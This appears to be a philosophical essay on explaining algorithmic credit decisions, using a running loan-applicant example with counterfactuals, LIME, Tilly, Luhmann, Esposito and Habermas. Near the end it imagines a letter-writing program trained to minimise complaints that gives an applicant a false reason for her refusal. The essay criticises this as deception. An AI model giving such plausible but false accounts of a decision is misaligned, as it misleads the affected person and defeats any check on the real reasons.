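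Suppose the median absolute deviation at Ana's bank is 20 for income and 5 for debt. Earning 5 more then counts as a change of 0.25, and owing 2.5 less as a change of 0.5, so the method tells her that she earned too little. At a second bank, which uses the same scoring formula but has different customers, both deviations are 10. There the income change counts as 0.5 and the debt change as 0.25, so the method tells her that she owed too much. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object that such scales are somewhat arbitrary from the applicant's point of view. Postcode is even harder to scale, because if fewer than half of the applicants live in listed postcodes, its median absolute deviation is zero, and someone at the bank has to decide by hand how much a change of postcode counts.

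An experiment by Wachter and colleagues shows how much the choice of distance measure matters. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam scores and race. With a simple measure, some counterfactuals changed students' earlier grade averages to −1.6 or 8.4, which are impossible. When they adjusted the measure for how widely each factor varies, the grades stayed within a normal range. With both measures, the counterfactuals for black students changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions for them depended on their race.

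Counterfactuals can provide evidence of discrimination, but they can't rule it out. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts the decision depended on. They recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, and they expect statistical studies of many decisions to be better at finding systematic bias.

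Barocas and colleagues think the method may even steer people away from the factors that matter most to them. Good advice concerns what an applicant can easily change, so a method that gives it will leave out race, and probably Ana's address too, since moving house costs far more than paying off 2,500 euros. She might conclude that she was refused because of something she could control.

Official guidance on American credit law suggests a different comparison, although Barocas and colleagues say it is unclear whether lenders use it. The lender looks for the factors on which the applicant did worst compared with people who only just passed. Suppose those people earn 78 and owe 12 on average, and one in five lives in a listed postcode. Their average score is 78 − 24 − 3 = 51. Ana does 2 points better than they do on income and 4 points better on debt, but 12 points worse on postcode. By this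 method, her postcode is the main reason for the refusal, and her debt counts in her favour.

An explanation that leaves out a factor can also give bad advice. For example, an applicant who earns 80, owes 17.5 and lives outside the listed postcodes scores 45. The bank tells him that a debt of 15 would have been low enough. He moves to a cheaper flat and cuts his debt to 10, but the flat is in a listed postcode, so he scores 45 again. Barocas and colleagues describe a similar case, in which someone changes jobs to earn more without knowing that the lender also counts length of employment.

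Giving people more counterfactuals would help with all of this, but enough of them would reveal the whole model, which lenders want to keep secret. A lender that gives only a few chooses which ones. It could, for example, tell an applicant how to qualify for the loan that earns it the most interest. The software also determines part of the choice. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, a 2026 paper, distinguishes several types of counterfactual explanation and shows that nearly all existing methods produce only one.

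### Surrogate models

Another way to explain a program is to build a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the program's outputs and that people can read. The best-known method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. To explain why a program put a text in a certain category, LIME does the following:

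1. It represents the text in terms that people understand, such as a list of the words in it.
2. It makes thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of the words missing.
3. It runs the original program on every copy and records the output.
4. It gives more weight to the copies that most resemble the original text.
5. It fits a simple weighted sum to these results, using only a few words, such as ten.
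6. It presents those words and their weights as the explanation.

The simple model only has to match the program on texts similar to the one in question, just as a straight line can match a short stretch of a curve.

LIME often finds the right factors. Ribeiro and colleagues tested it on models that used at most ten words from each text, so they knew which words counted, and it recovered over 90% of them. They also applied it to a program that distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the program was relying on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. In another experiment, they trained a program to tell wolves from huskies, deliberately using photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them. Of 27 students with some training in machine learning, 10 trusted the program before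 they saw LIME's explanations and 3 did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible factor rose from 12 to 25.

Rudin argues that such explanations can't be completely faithful. If a surrogate computed exactly what the original does, the original would be unnecessary. A surrogate that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong about it the other 10%, and the person who gets an explanation can't tell whether hers is one of the wrong ones. Rudin also doesn't think readable models must be less accurate, since one with three rules about age and past crimes predicts rearrest as well as COMPAS.

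As Rudin's example of race and rearrest showed, a surrogate can also match the outputs while naming the wrong factor. Rudin thinks journalists at ProPublica made this mistake when they built a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depends on race. The opposite mistake would make a discriminatory program look innocent, for example if the program predicted rearrest from ethnicity and a surrogate explained its predictions by age.

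Suppose there are 100 people, of whom 45 belong to a certain ethnic group and are under 25, and 45 are neither. Another 5 belong to the group but are older, and the last 5 are under 25 but don't belong to it. The program predicts rearrest for everyone in the group, and the surrogate predicts it for everyone under 25. The two agree about 90 people, yet age affected none of the program's predictions. The explanation "because you are under 25" is false for all 50 people who would receive it, including the 45 whose predictions the surrogate got right. The 90% agreement therefore doesn't measure how often the explanation is true. Woodward's test would reveal the error. If someone changes the recorded age of a young man in the group to 40, the program still predicts rearrest, but if they change his recorded ethnicity, it doesn't.

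A defender of LIME can reply that this surrogate was trained on records in which age and ethnicity usually went together. LIME makes its own altered copies and varies each feature separately, which is close to what Woodward recommends, so it should be able to separate their effects. This reply holds as long as ethnicity is among the features that LIME varies. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that some explanations cannot be given in the terms available. If a program labels sepia photographs as "retro", for example, no list of regions in the picture will explain why. They also admit that a simple weighted sum may fit the program's behavior badly even near the case being explained, and suggest measuring the fit and reporting it to the user. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that LIME's random sampling is a source of uncertainty.

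Rudin proposes calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. That seems right for a surrogate tested only by comparing outputs, and recent work supports the distinction. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examines the use of open language models to explain closed ones, whose inner workings outsiders can't inspect. It finds that two models can give matching outputs, or even have similar mechanisms, while differing in which parts of the input mattered. It therefore recommends testing a surrogate on the kind of question it will be used to answer. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found that surrogates could match a neural network's predictions closely and still lose what made the network more accurate than simpler models. Some predicted worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

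Rudin's argument that a faithful explanation would have to equal the original model applies to a surrogate meant to reproduce the whole model, but not to every kind of explanation. A true statement about one decision can reveal much less. Rudin's later paper with Zhong and Chen, *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025), depends on this difference. It considers lenders who want to explain their refusals truthfully while keeping their models secret. The lenders' models consist of rules, and a refused applicant receives a set of conditions that she meets and that together suffice for refusal.

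Zhong and colleagues tried this on three credit datasets, and none of their explanations fitted an applicant the model had approved. When they treated LIME's explanations as rules too, the false positive rates were 19.78%, 15.71% and 3.33%. This is a severe test for LIME, which offers approximations rather than exact rules, but a refused applicant could easily read its output as a rule.

If Ana's bank used this method, it would have to mention her postcode, because no true rule that covers her case omits it. But Zhong and colleagues protect the lender's secrets by adding conditions that the applicant meets. If the model refuses everyone with an income below 5,000, the lender may tell a young applicant that it refuses people with an income below 5,000 who are 20 or younger. They count this as faithful, since the lender could have split its rule into one for younger and one for older people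 without changing any decision. Everyone who fits the description is refused, but age made no difference, and a nineteen-year-old would naturally think it had. Ana's letter could likewise list her income, debt and postcode along with three conditions that had no effect, and she would not know which of the six to dispute.

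## Tilly's four kinds of reasons

If the loan officer were Ana's brother, he would tell her what had happened to her application rather than list six conditions, and she would be hurt if he recited the lending rules. The refusal and its causes would be the same either way. Charles Tilly (1929–2008), an American sociologist known mainly for his work on revolutions and states, tried to explain such differences in how people give reasons in *Why?* (2006), a short book that Esposito later drew on.

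In *Let's have your story*, Adam Phillips says Tilly's book grew out of frustration with how journalists, students and other social scientists explained complicated events. They kept pointing to the decisions of a few influential people and neglected unintended consequences and small effects that add up. Tilly told them that social life is more like a conversation than a grand master's plan for a chess game, but he rarely persuaded anyone. So he began to study which reasons people accept, and from whom.

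In the first chapter of *Why?*, excerpted on Barnes & Noble's page for the book, Tilly calls human beings "reason-giving animals". He defines reasons as organized answers to the question why X does, did or should do Y, where X can be a person, God, communism or "just plain Them". The word "should" makes this definition very wide. Tilly counts as reasons the answers both to why the bank refused Ana and to why it should refuse people like her, though these are different questions.

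### Formulas and cause-and-effect accounts

Tilly sorts reasons by two distinctions, according to AcaWiki's summary of his book *Why?*. The first is between formulas, which only have to suit the occasion or the rules, and accounts of what caused what. The second is between popular reasons, which anyone can give and follow, and specialised ones. Together, these make four kinds of reason, and Ana's bank could use any of them.

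| Kind of reason | Form | Users | An answer to Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention | Formula | Anyone | "We can't say yes to everybody." |
| Story | Cause and effect | Anyone | "Last year the manager lent to two people with debts like yours. Both stopped paying, and now he is strict with everyone." |
| Code | Formula | Specialists | "Our rules require a score of 50, and yours is 45." |
| Technical account | Cause and effect | Specialists | "Customers with debts and addresses like yours have missed more payments, so our model gives them lower scores." |

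These answers could all be true at once. Ana's address appears only in the technical account, although the score in the code also depends on it.

Conventions are the stock reasons people give for a lapse, an oddity or a stroke of luck, such as "my train was late", "he's just a lucky guy", or calling oneself a klutz after spilling coffee. Potthast (2009), in *Charles Tilly (2006). Why?*, quotes Tilly's view that such reasons must suit the situation, and that their acceptability "does not depend on their truth", let alone on how much they explain.

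People use stories to explain events too strange or serious for a convention, such as a friend's betrayal or the attacks of September 11, 2001. In a story, the personalities and desires of a few characters drive events in a definite time and place. A story usually has a moral. It almost always leaves out simultaneous causes, effects that build up gradually, the surroundings, mistakes, unintended consequences and feedback.

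Tilly gives the example of Jerry Falwell, a television preacher who had supported racial segregation. Falwell said he changed his mind when the black man who shined his shoes asked when he could join Falwell's church. Potthast points out that this story leaves out the political mobilisation of the time. Malcolm Gladwell describes a similar case in a review that *Our reasons for giving reasons* reproduces in part. The sociologist Francesca Polletta interviewed participants in the civil-rights sit-ins of the 1960s, and they repeatedly described the protests as spontaneous, leaving out the civil-rights organisations, teachers and churches behind them.

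A code consists of categories, procedures for ordering evidence and rules of interpretation. Someone who gives a reason from a code shows whether a case conforms to it. A court can declare a man the heir because the will meets the requirements of probate law, whether or not the dead woman wanted him to have the money. In *Why?*, Müller (2022) retells Tilly's story of an official in Milan who would not let Tilly and his wife photocopy or photograph the city's old budget records. The official said he was bound by the law, so they copied the records by hand. He did not have to say why the law forbade photographs. Gladwell's own example is a loan officer who tells an applicant that he doesn't meet the required standard of creditworthiness.

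Technical accounts explain causes and effects in the terms of a specialised discipline. Elaine Duch was on the 88th floor of the World Trade Center when a plane hit it, and a structural engineer, a dermatologist and an orthopaedic surgeon could each give a different technical account of what happened to her. Such accounts often depend on codes. A sociologist explaining a rise in crime first needs rules about what counts as a crime, and Ana's bank needs a rule about what counts as a missed payment.

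### Reasons and relationships

Tilly's main claim is that the right kind of reason depends on the relationship between the person who gives it and the person who receives it. After two planes nearly collide, an air traffic controller can, without lying, tell an acquaintance at a party that this happens all the time, give a colleague a longer and more technical explanation, and write an exhaustive report for the head of his division.

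Tilly concludes that technical accounts are not always better than conventions. He also denies that people choose a kind of reason because of their character. Gladwell mentions a mother who scolds her son Timothy for telling tales but listens when his father tells her the same sort of thing. She is not being capricious, because a husband is allowed to give her kinds of reasons that a son is not.

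According to Tilly, people give reasons to confirm, negotiate or repair their connection with one another, rather than out of "some universal craving for truth or coherence". Gladwell illustrates this with a husband who tells his wife that he has been too busy for the two of them since he started his new job. This is a story, which he tells to try to save the marriage. When he wants to leave, he says "It's not you—it's me", which is a convention, and his wife learns more from the switch away from a story than from the words.

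This example fits badly with Tilly's posthumous article, *Another View of Conventions* (2010). Tilly held there that conventions work best when people are simply confirming a relation, and that people establishing, contesting, changing or ending one are more likely to use the other three kinds of reasons. But the husband in Gladwell's example ends his marriage with a convention. Perhaps he is already treating his wife as a mere acquaintance, but if Tilly's theory allows that much freedom in describing a relation, it could accommodate almost any choice of reason.

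Müller reports Tilly's view that a brief reason is enough between strangers, while a long one may seem intrusive or embarrassing. Friends and relatives expect more detail and are more likely to reject a convention and ask for something better, which is why "We can't say yes to everybody" was not an acceptable reason from Ana's brother.

### Rank

Tilly ends the book with several generalisations about unequal power. People who rank above the receiver or are distant from her tend to give formulas, thereby claiming superiority or distance. Publishers Weekly's *Why?* (2006) summarises part of this by saying that we use codes with people we have power over, but not with those who have power over us.

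A receiver who disputes the claim usually says she doubts the formula and asks how and why the thing actually happened. If the formula is a code she knows well, she can instead show that the giver has misused it. If she can visibly affect the giver's welfare, he will move from formulas towards causes and effects, even if he outranks her. Müller's example is a medical malpractice lawsuit, which can force a doctor to account for what he did.

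Ana is a stranger to the bank and needs its money, so Tilly would expect her to get a code. If her file still listed a loan she had paid off, she could use the bank's own rules to challenge the decision. She could also ask how her score came to be 45, and a full answer would reveal the postcode penalty. A customer with two million euros on deposit would probably hear about the penalty without asking.

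Sometimes the powerful give no reason at all. Potthast cites two of Tilly's examples: a patient who waits for hours in an emergency room, and the American government, which never justified leaving the effects of fire out of its calculations of nuclear damage.

### Experts and superior stories

Much professional work consists of turning one kind of reason into another. A lawyer takes a client's story, restates it in legal categories, and teaches the client to help with the translation. This has drawbacks. When a patient dies, the family may want to know who did what, but according to Prospect's *Charles Tilly* (2005), malpractice inquiries generally focus more on whether people followed the rules. Gladwell says that codes make the law fair because they are impersonal, but that this also leaves victims no room for their anger and experiences.

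Experts also translate in the other direction. A doctor may understand an illness biochemically but explain it to the patient with conventions and stories. Tilly thought that specialists who want to reach the public should tell "superior stories", which keep the form of an ordinary story but draw on specialised knowledge. His model was Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, a bestseller on why the societies of Eurasia came to dominate those of other continents. Diamond points to their weapons, metalworking and resistance to disease, and then to deeper causes, such as the wild plants and animals each continent started with.

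Müller reproduces Tilly's instructions for writing a superior story. The writer should limit the setting, reduce the number of actors and actions, say as little as possible about feedback or about indirect, simultaneous and environmental effects, and adapt the story to the audience. But every element, especially the causal mechanisms, should have an explicit and defensible counterpart in the specialised discipline. A superior story may therefore be much simpler than the truth, but it may not invent causes. Castañeda (2009), in *Charles Tilly*, says that Tilly preferred this way of writing in his late work, where he also looked for the causal mechanisms that connect personal interactions with large social changes.

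Ana's bank could follow these instructions by telling her that borrowers in some parts of the city have missed more payments, so it now sets a lower debt limit there. Her debt is above that limit, though it would be acceptable in most of the city. Ana could understand and dispute this explanation without seeing the scoring formula.

But the bank could follow the instructions and tell Ana only that her debt was too high for her income. Both income and debt have counterparts in the scoring model, and leaving out the postcode reduces the number of causes, as Tilly recommends. A statistician at the bank might refuse to defend this as a summary of the model. But Tilly's rule restricts only what a story may include, not what it may omit, so it protects Ana better against an invented cause than against a convenient selection of true ones.

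### Motives, excuses and justifications

Earlier sociologists had also studied reasons as a kind of talk. Max Weber had defined a motive as a meaning that seems, to the person acting or to an observer, an adequate ground for the act. In 1940, according to the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, C. Wright Mills turned from such motives to the words people use to justify their acts to others. He called these words vocabularies of motive, and thought that different situations have different ones. In a bank, "risk" is an acceptable motive for refusing a loan but dislike of people from the applicant's neighbourhood is not, so an officer who dislikes Ana's neighbourhood will know to write "risk". He may come to describe the decision to himself in the same way.

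A researcher using Mills's approach can find that bank staff nearly always cite risk, but not how often risk decided the matter. In *Reexamining Mills on Motive*, Campbell (1991) blames sociology's neglect of motives on this shift from studying motives to studying talk about them. Tilly mentions Mills only briefly and, according to Müller, does so to accuse him of confusing motives with reasons. The accusation is a little surprising, since Tilly also says much more about the reasons people offer than about the motives they act on.

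In *Accounts*, Scott and Lyman (1968) examined the statements people make when their behaviour is unexpected or improper. They thought these accounts bridge the gap between what someone did and what others expected, and divided them into excuses and justifications. People who give an excuse admit that the act was bad but deny full responsibility for it, while those who give a justification accept responsibility but deny that the act was bad. If Ana's bank says that a computer fault deleted half her file, it is giving an excuse. If it accepts responsibility for refusing her but says that her debts made the refusal right, it is giving a justification.

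The distinction between excuses and justifications is close to the one between explanatory and normative reasons. An excuse usually cites a cause and is false if that cause was not at work, whereas a justification can be sound even if it played no part in the decision. But Scott and Lyman, whom Poulson (2017) quotes, define excuses as "socially approved vocabularies" for reducing responsibility, so excuses also depend on what other people will accept.

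People often work out an account together. *Cooperative accounts* argues that earlier studies gave this too little attention because they described one side as offering an account and the other as judging it. Sometimes the injured party supplies the excuse, as when a host tells a late guest that the traffic must have been terrible and the guest gratefully agrees. This avoids conflict, although the host doesn't know why the guest was late.

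### Accepted reasons and good reasons

Tilly's book appears to support the reasons view. He describes people who routinely explain themselves without revealing any mechanism, and he denies that the most detailed account is always the best. For example, the air traffic controller would bore people at the party if he recited his report.

But stories and technical accounts contain causal claims, and anyone can object that those claims are wrong. The sit-in stories that Polletta heard were presumably sincere, but a historian could still correct them. Tilly's remarks on rank also partly support the disclosure view. He thinks that people who distrust a formula normally ask for causes and effects, so the weaker party often answers back by demanding to know what really happened.

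Even formulas depend on the truth more than Tilly suggests. If a woman arrives late and blames the train, her friend will probably accept this without checking the timetable. Because he believed her, he will feel deceived if he later hears she was in a café round the corner. Other conventions deceive nobody. Someone who declines a dinner by saying "We're otherwise engaged that evening" may not expect the host to believe it, and the host may not mind. The bank's letter is more like the excuse about the train, because Ana may rely on it and spend a year paying off debts.

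A code can mislead in the same way. "Our rules require a score of 50, and yours is 45" may be correct even if the officer never looked at the score. Tilly's distinction between formulas and causal accounts therefore doesn't remove Davidson's problem.

Tilly writes that his book "worries little about whether the reasons people give are right or wrong", and his opening pages on September 11 show how much this leaves out. Craig Marquis, a duty manager at American Airlines, learned that hijackers had taken over Flight 11 and that it had turned south. He remembered earlier hijackings, assumed that the plane would land, and ordered his staff to tell the airports at Newark and JFK to expect it. Gary Smiley, a paramedic who had been at the World Trade Center when it was bombed in 1993, saw the second plane hit and told people that this was an attack, which got them moving. Both men reasoned sensibly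 from experience, but only Smiley was right. Tilly says that the hijackers soon proved Marquis wrong, which Tilly could not have known from the social process of giving reasons.

Tilly's generalisations may describe how banks behave, but if we treated the reasons that fit a relation as good ones, we would let a bank explain less to the customers who can do least about it. A code fits Ana's relation to the bank because she is a stranger with no power over it. If the bank discovered that she was a journalist, the manager might start to talk about causes, and the original letter would no longer fit, even though nothing about her application or the refusal had changed.

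Several reviewers found little new in the book. Publishers Weekly called its insights "hardly original" and the book uneven. Times Higher Education, reviewing Tilly's sequel *Credit and Blame* in 2008, complained of banality and said his engrossing examples distract casual readers from asking whether they shed any light on the subject. These criticisms are too harsh on his claims about rank, which researchers could test by comparing what a bank tells its rich and poor customers. But Tilly's cases, though well chosen, can't replace such a test.

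Müller objects that Tilly never explains why there are four kinds of reasons, or whether they cover everything. Tilly claims that nobody before him had analysed reason-giving broadly enough, but he passes over much of psychology and the large philosophical literature on reasons and causes, some of which would have helped him. Among the reactions to September 11 that Potthast quotes from the book, the story is that terrorists did it and lax officials let them. The code is that "we must combat terror" because we have freedom to defend. This code is about what the country should do next, and doesn't explain the attack. Tilly's kinds of reasons are therefore not always competing answers to the same question.

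Potthast's main complaint is that Tilly is interested in inequality between people who give reasons and people who receive them but has no theory of it, and never explains how the giving of reasons ends. He says the world would be uninhabitable if no justification ever settled anything. Ana may stop asking because the bank has convinced her, or because she has no time or money to go on. In both cases, an observer would see her accept the bank's reason.

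## Luhmann on communication and Esposito's argument from it

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann (1927–1998) thought that nobody can see whether someone else is convinced, because people have no access to each other's minds. On his theory, people communicate by reacting to what others say and do. Elena Esposito uses this theory to argue that a program can explain its decisions even if nobody can follow its workings.

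### Closed minds

Luhmann denied that communication ever transfers a thought from one person to another. The loan officer's thought stays with him, and when Ana reads his letter she forms a thought of her own, which may be quite different. Many people do picture communication as a transfer, and the mathematician Claude Shannon described it this way in the 1940s. In his model, a sender encodes a message and transmits it through a channel, and a receiver decodes it. Applied to conversation, this would mean that the officer puts a thought into words and Ana takes the same thought out again. But Shannon was solving an engineering problem and deliberately ignored what messages mean.

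Luhmann therefore treated minds and communication as separate systems. A mind consists of thoughts and perceptions that lead to more thoughts and perceptions, while a social system, such as the law, consists of communications that respond to earlier ones. Ana can write the bank an angry letter, but their correspondence then continues from the letter, not from her anger. Keenan and Sokol (2023) explain in *Mind the Gap!* that, oddly, this makes people part of society's surroundings rather than part of society. They mention Hans-Georg Moeller, who calls this a fourth insult to humanism, after those of Copernicus, Darwin and Freud.

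Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, describes the three selections that make up a communication in Luhmann's sense. The sender selects *information*, one thing to say out of everything they might have said, and an *utterance*, the wording, tone and form in which they say it. The recipient completes the communication with an *understanding*, by telling the information apart from the utterance and interpreting both. The information in Ana's letter is that her debts are too high. The utterance is an unsigned form letter, from which she may gather that nobody looked at her case. If she throws the letter away unopened, no communication has taken place.

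Luhmann uses "understanding" in a weak sense, for the way the next communication takes up the last one, for example by treating a remark as a joke. Åkerstrøm Andersen (2001) stresses in *The Undecidability of Decision* that the term does not refer to a state of mind. If the bank means Ana's credit card debt and she writes back about her mortgage, she has misunderstood the letter in the ordinary sense, but in Luhmann's sense the communication has worked.

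### Double contingency

Luhmann's *Social Systems* (1995) devotes a chapter to how people who can't see into each other's minds manage to cooperate, a problem sociologists call double contingency. When two people meet, each could act in many ways, and each knows that the same is true of the other. If both wait to see what the other will do, neither can begin. The sociologist Talcott Parsons thought they could overcome this problem only because they already shared norms and values.

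Luhmann thought much less was enough. One person makes a tentative start, perhaps with a friendly look or a gift, and waits to see how the other takes it. The other reacts, the first adjusts, and after a while each has some idea of what to expect. He compared them to two black boxes interacting. Each learns how the other tends to react without finding out how it works inside.

Suppose Ana applies for a bank loan. She doesn't know what the loan officer will do with her application, and he doesn't know whether she will repay. He asks for payslips and she sends them, then he asks for a guarantor and she offers her sister. They may agree on a contract without either having learned what the other was thinking, and Luhmann seems right that much cooperation is like this. But the officer asked for the payslips because he wanted to know what Ana earns. He would have minded if they were forged, even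 though forged ones would have kept the negotiation going just as well.

### Reasons and decisions

Luhmann called explanations "reformulations with the added benefit of better connectivity". By connectivity he meant how easily further communication can follow. If the bank writes "Refused, code 7", Ana can do little except ask what code 7 is. If it restates the refusal by saying that her debts are too high for her income, she can ask for the limit, point out that she has already paid off one loan, or offer to pay off another. Under this definition, the restatement need not be true or match what the officer was thinking.

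Luhmann also had an unusual view of decisions, which Åkerstrøm Andersen traces partly to the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster. Von Foerster held that only undecidable questions can be decided. If a calculation or proof settles a question, there is nothing left to decide. People make decisions only where the reasons leave more than one answer open, so every decision shows that it could have gone another way.

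This makes decisions vulnerable, because anyone who notices the alternatives can ask to reopen the matter. Organisations therefore try to make their choices look forced. Managers may say that the market leaves them no alternative, or that the matter can't wait. They may divide a large choice into steps so small that each seems to follow from the last. Or they may discuss what the managing director and the other departments want until agreeing seems the only option. Even then, a decision counts as one only if later communications treat it as settled, so many meetings begin by approving the minutes of the previous meeting.

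By this standard, the program at Ana's bank makes no decision when it subtracts 20 and 15 from 80. People at the bank made the decisions when they chose to penalise certain postcodes and to require a score of 50. Records of missed payments may have given them a reason, but did not oblige them to use postcodes. The statement "Our rules require a score of 50, and yours is 45" makes their choice look like arithmetic. *Transparency versus explanation* (Esposito, 2021) says that algorithms now make decisions and that these decisions are what need explaining. Most people talk this way, but Luhmann's stricter usage might help Ana more, since it directs her question to whoever set the penalty.

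Davidson's question remains, because a reason can fall short of determining a decision and still be the one on which people acted. The bank's managers may have wavered over the postcode penalty and then adopted it because of the missed payments. The payments did not settle the matter, but without them the managers might have chosen otherwise. Luhmann's claim is also compatible with the idea that events in the managers' brains determined what each of them would say.

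### Esposito's argument

Esposito first presented "Does Explainability Require Transparency?" in June 2022 at the Bielefeld conference that opened a large research programme on explanation as something the explainer and the recipient construct together. In *Explaining Machines*, Esposito (2023) says that the organisers deliberately chose an ambiguous title. "Explaining machines" could mean machines that explain themselves or people explaining machines.

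Esposito wanted to get rid of the supposed trade-off between how well a program performs and whether it can be explained. She argues that a program can be explained even if it isn't readable. The trade-off seems to arise because programs that learn from large amounts of data often perform best when nobody can follow how they reach their results. David Weinberger, who writes about technology, warned that demanding explanations could mean forcing a program to be "artificially stupid". Rudin responds differently from Esposito, denying that readable models must perform worse.

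Her argument has five steps:

1. An explanation is a communication, which someone gives in answer to a request.
2. Communication does not require access to the other party's inner processes.
3. An explanation succeeds if the recipient understands enough to respond, object or elaborate.
4. A program can produce communications of this kind about its results, or a second program can do so for it.
5. An opaque program can therefore explain its decisions while remaining opaque.

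Luhmann had people in mind, so the claim that a program can take part in communication needs support. A program expects nothing of Ana, and there is no real double contingency between them. But as Fenoglio explains Esposito's view, the program's replies are neither random nor fully predictable to the user, which is enough for her to treat them as answers and build on them. Only the recipient needs to understand what the program writes. In *Beyond Artificial Intelligence How Algorithms Communicate without Understanding*, Esposito applies this to ChatGPT and says that its users create their own information from what it produces.

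Esposito also argues that post-hoc explanations work like the explanations people give. People act first and then, if someone asks, give an account that suits the person asking, as Tilly and Mills observed. An explanation program can likewise restate a result afterwards in words, pictures or examples, and give different users different versions.

Esposito expects an explanation to differ from the information the program used, but the difference might be only in form. If the bank's program doubles a figure and subtracts it from another, and the letter says that Ana's debts were too high, nobody should complain. The explanation might also differ in content, by naming a factor the program never used. Esposito's comparison with neurons supports only a difference in form, since people can give their real reasons in ordinary words without mentioning their neurons. To allow a difference in content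 as well, she needs the claim that an explanation succeeds once the recipient can respond, object or elaborate.

### What people can't see but still care about

Explanations are communications, but so are weather forecasts, and a forecast that everyone understands may be wrong. People can also find an explanation that nobody has given. If an auditor resubmits Ana's application with a different postcode and the program approves it, the auditor has discovered part of the reason for the refusal. A follower of Luhmann could answer that this becomes an explanation in society only when the auditor reports it, but the report would be true because of what the program did, however well other people could respond to it.

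The claim that communication needs no access to inner processes is much stronger. Ana manages without seeing anyone else's thoughts, but it doesn't follow that she is indifferent to them. A doctor can't feel a patient's pain, but he asks where it hurts and wants a true answer. Jurors can't look into a witness's memory, but they care whether she is remembering or inventing. If Ana saw a message in which the officer said he refused her to keep people from her neighbourhood out of the bank, she would regard his letter about her debts as a lie, not as one reformulation among several.

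Esposito's best evidence comes from the law. In her 2021 article, she points out that a judge's written reasons state the legal grounds for the judgment, not what went through the judge's mind, and that lawyers can dispute those grounds without knowing anything about the judge's psychology. She quotes Luhmann's remark that it is enough to regulate "the presentation, not the production of the decision". Judgments do show that public justification can matter more than psychological history. But a higher court can set aside even a well-argued judgment if the judge is found to have taken a bribe. Luhmann himself wrote that a legal justification must be such that "it convinces everyone that it has convinced its author". This requirement would make little sense if readers didn't care whether the reasons had in fact convinced the judge.

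The same article raises the concern that programs' explanations are too precise. Legal arguments usually allow more than one reasonable reading, and lawyers contest a judgment by proposing a different one. If a program sets out a series of formal steps, a lawyer can look for a mistake in them but can't challenge the program's interpretation, because it has none. This may be a serious problem when a case depends on what "reasonable care" means. The concern is less convincing for loans, because "We subtracted 15 points because of your address" is exact, and Ana could dispute it more easily than a vague remark about her circumstances. She would have to argue with the people who adopted the rule, since they, unlike the program, have an interpretation to defend.

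The comparison with people who explain themselves afterwards also proves less than it seems to. A secretary who writes the minutes after a meeting doesn't repeat the committee's decision process, but may still record correctly why the committee decided as it did. An account produced later, by a separate process, can be accurate if whoever produces it has good information about the decision. Some people do invent their reasons afterwards, but others criticise this as rationalising when they find out, so it is a poor argument for building programs that do the same.

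### A false explanation that works

Suppose Ana's bank adds a second program to write its refusal letters, and trains it to produce the letters that lead to the fewest complaints. This program tells Ana that she was refused because she has not been in her job long enough. That is false, because the scoring program uses only income, debt and postcode. But Ana did change jobs last year, and she finds the explanation plausible. She responds by asking how long would be enough, and the program replies that the bank prefers two years. She objects that she had already worked for the same firm as a contractor. She elaborates by sending her old contracts, and the program thanks her and says that only permanent employment counts.

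This explanation meets Esposito's condition as well as any could, but it is useless to Ana. If she waits until she has been in the job for two years and reapplies with the same income, debt and address, she will score 45 again.

Esposito could object that she asks for more than a lively correspondence. She writes that users must understand what the algorithm does well enough to control its results and perhaps contest them, and that communication should continue in a way that isn't arbitrary. Whether this objection succeeds depends on what she means by control. If Ana only has to feel that she knows what to do next, the false letter gives her control. If she must be able to change the result, the letter has to name something that affects it. Esposito's condition would then include much of what Doshi-Velez and colleagues ask for, and her theory would no longer show that an explanation can differ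 in content from what the program did.

She also admits that people may understand an explanation and still misuse the results, but that doesn't cover this case either, because Ana used the explanation sensibly and the problem was that it was false.

Federico Cabitza, whose reply appeared alongside Esposito's 2021 article, came close to this objection. He regards explanations as a means of persuasion. Programs that learn from data produce uncertain scores, which designers turn into definite answers by applying a threshold. An explanation can make such an answer look more certain than it is. Showing how a program works may make its advice more convincing, and therefore more likely to mislead people when it is wrong, which Cabitza calls the "white box paradox". He would rather people thought of these programs as distorting lenses on past cases than as partners in communication.

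Esposito answered that she agreed with him. She thought explanations should give people clues that let them use and control a machine's results independently, whether or not its computations are correct. This is a good reason to want explanations, but it doesn't remove the danger he described. People who follow clues can act independently of the machine only if the clues are reliable or if they have another way to check them.

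### Truth and sincerity

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who published a book-length debate with Luhmann in 1971, offers a way to explain what is wrong with the false letter. In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), he argued that anyone who speaks to reach an understanding claims that what they say is true, that it is right by norms the listener could accept, and that they mean it. The listener can challenge any of these claims, and the speaker then owes her an answer.

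If the bank writes that it refused Ana because she is new in her job, it claims that she is new in her job and that this is why it refused her. It also claims that a bank may properly refuse people for this reason, and that it is being honest with her. Ana can respond to the letter in Luhmann's sense whether or not these claims are true. But if she learns that her job had nothing to do with the refusal, she can say which claim was false.

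Habermas distinguished speech that aims at understanding from strategic speech, which aims only at getting the listener to do something. He thought deception depends on honest speech. The letter would have no effect on Ana if she knew a program had picked its wording to discourage complaints. It persuades her because she believes the bank is telling the truth, so it meets Esposito's condition only because she assumes the bank is meeting a stricter one.

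Ana mainly needs the reason she is given to be the real reason for the decision. Sincerity would not guarantee that, since an officer who has deceived himself about his motive would sincerely give her the wrong reason. A program can't be sincere or insincere in the way he can, but its statement that her job counted against her is still true or false.

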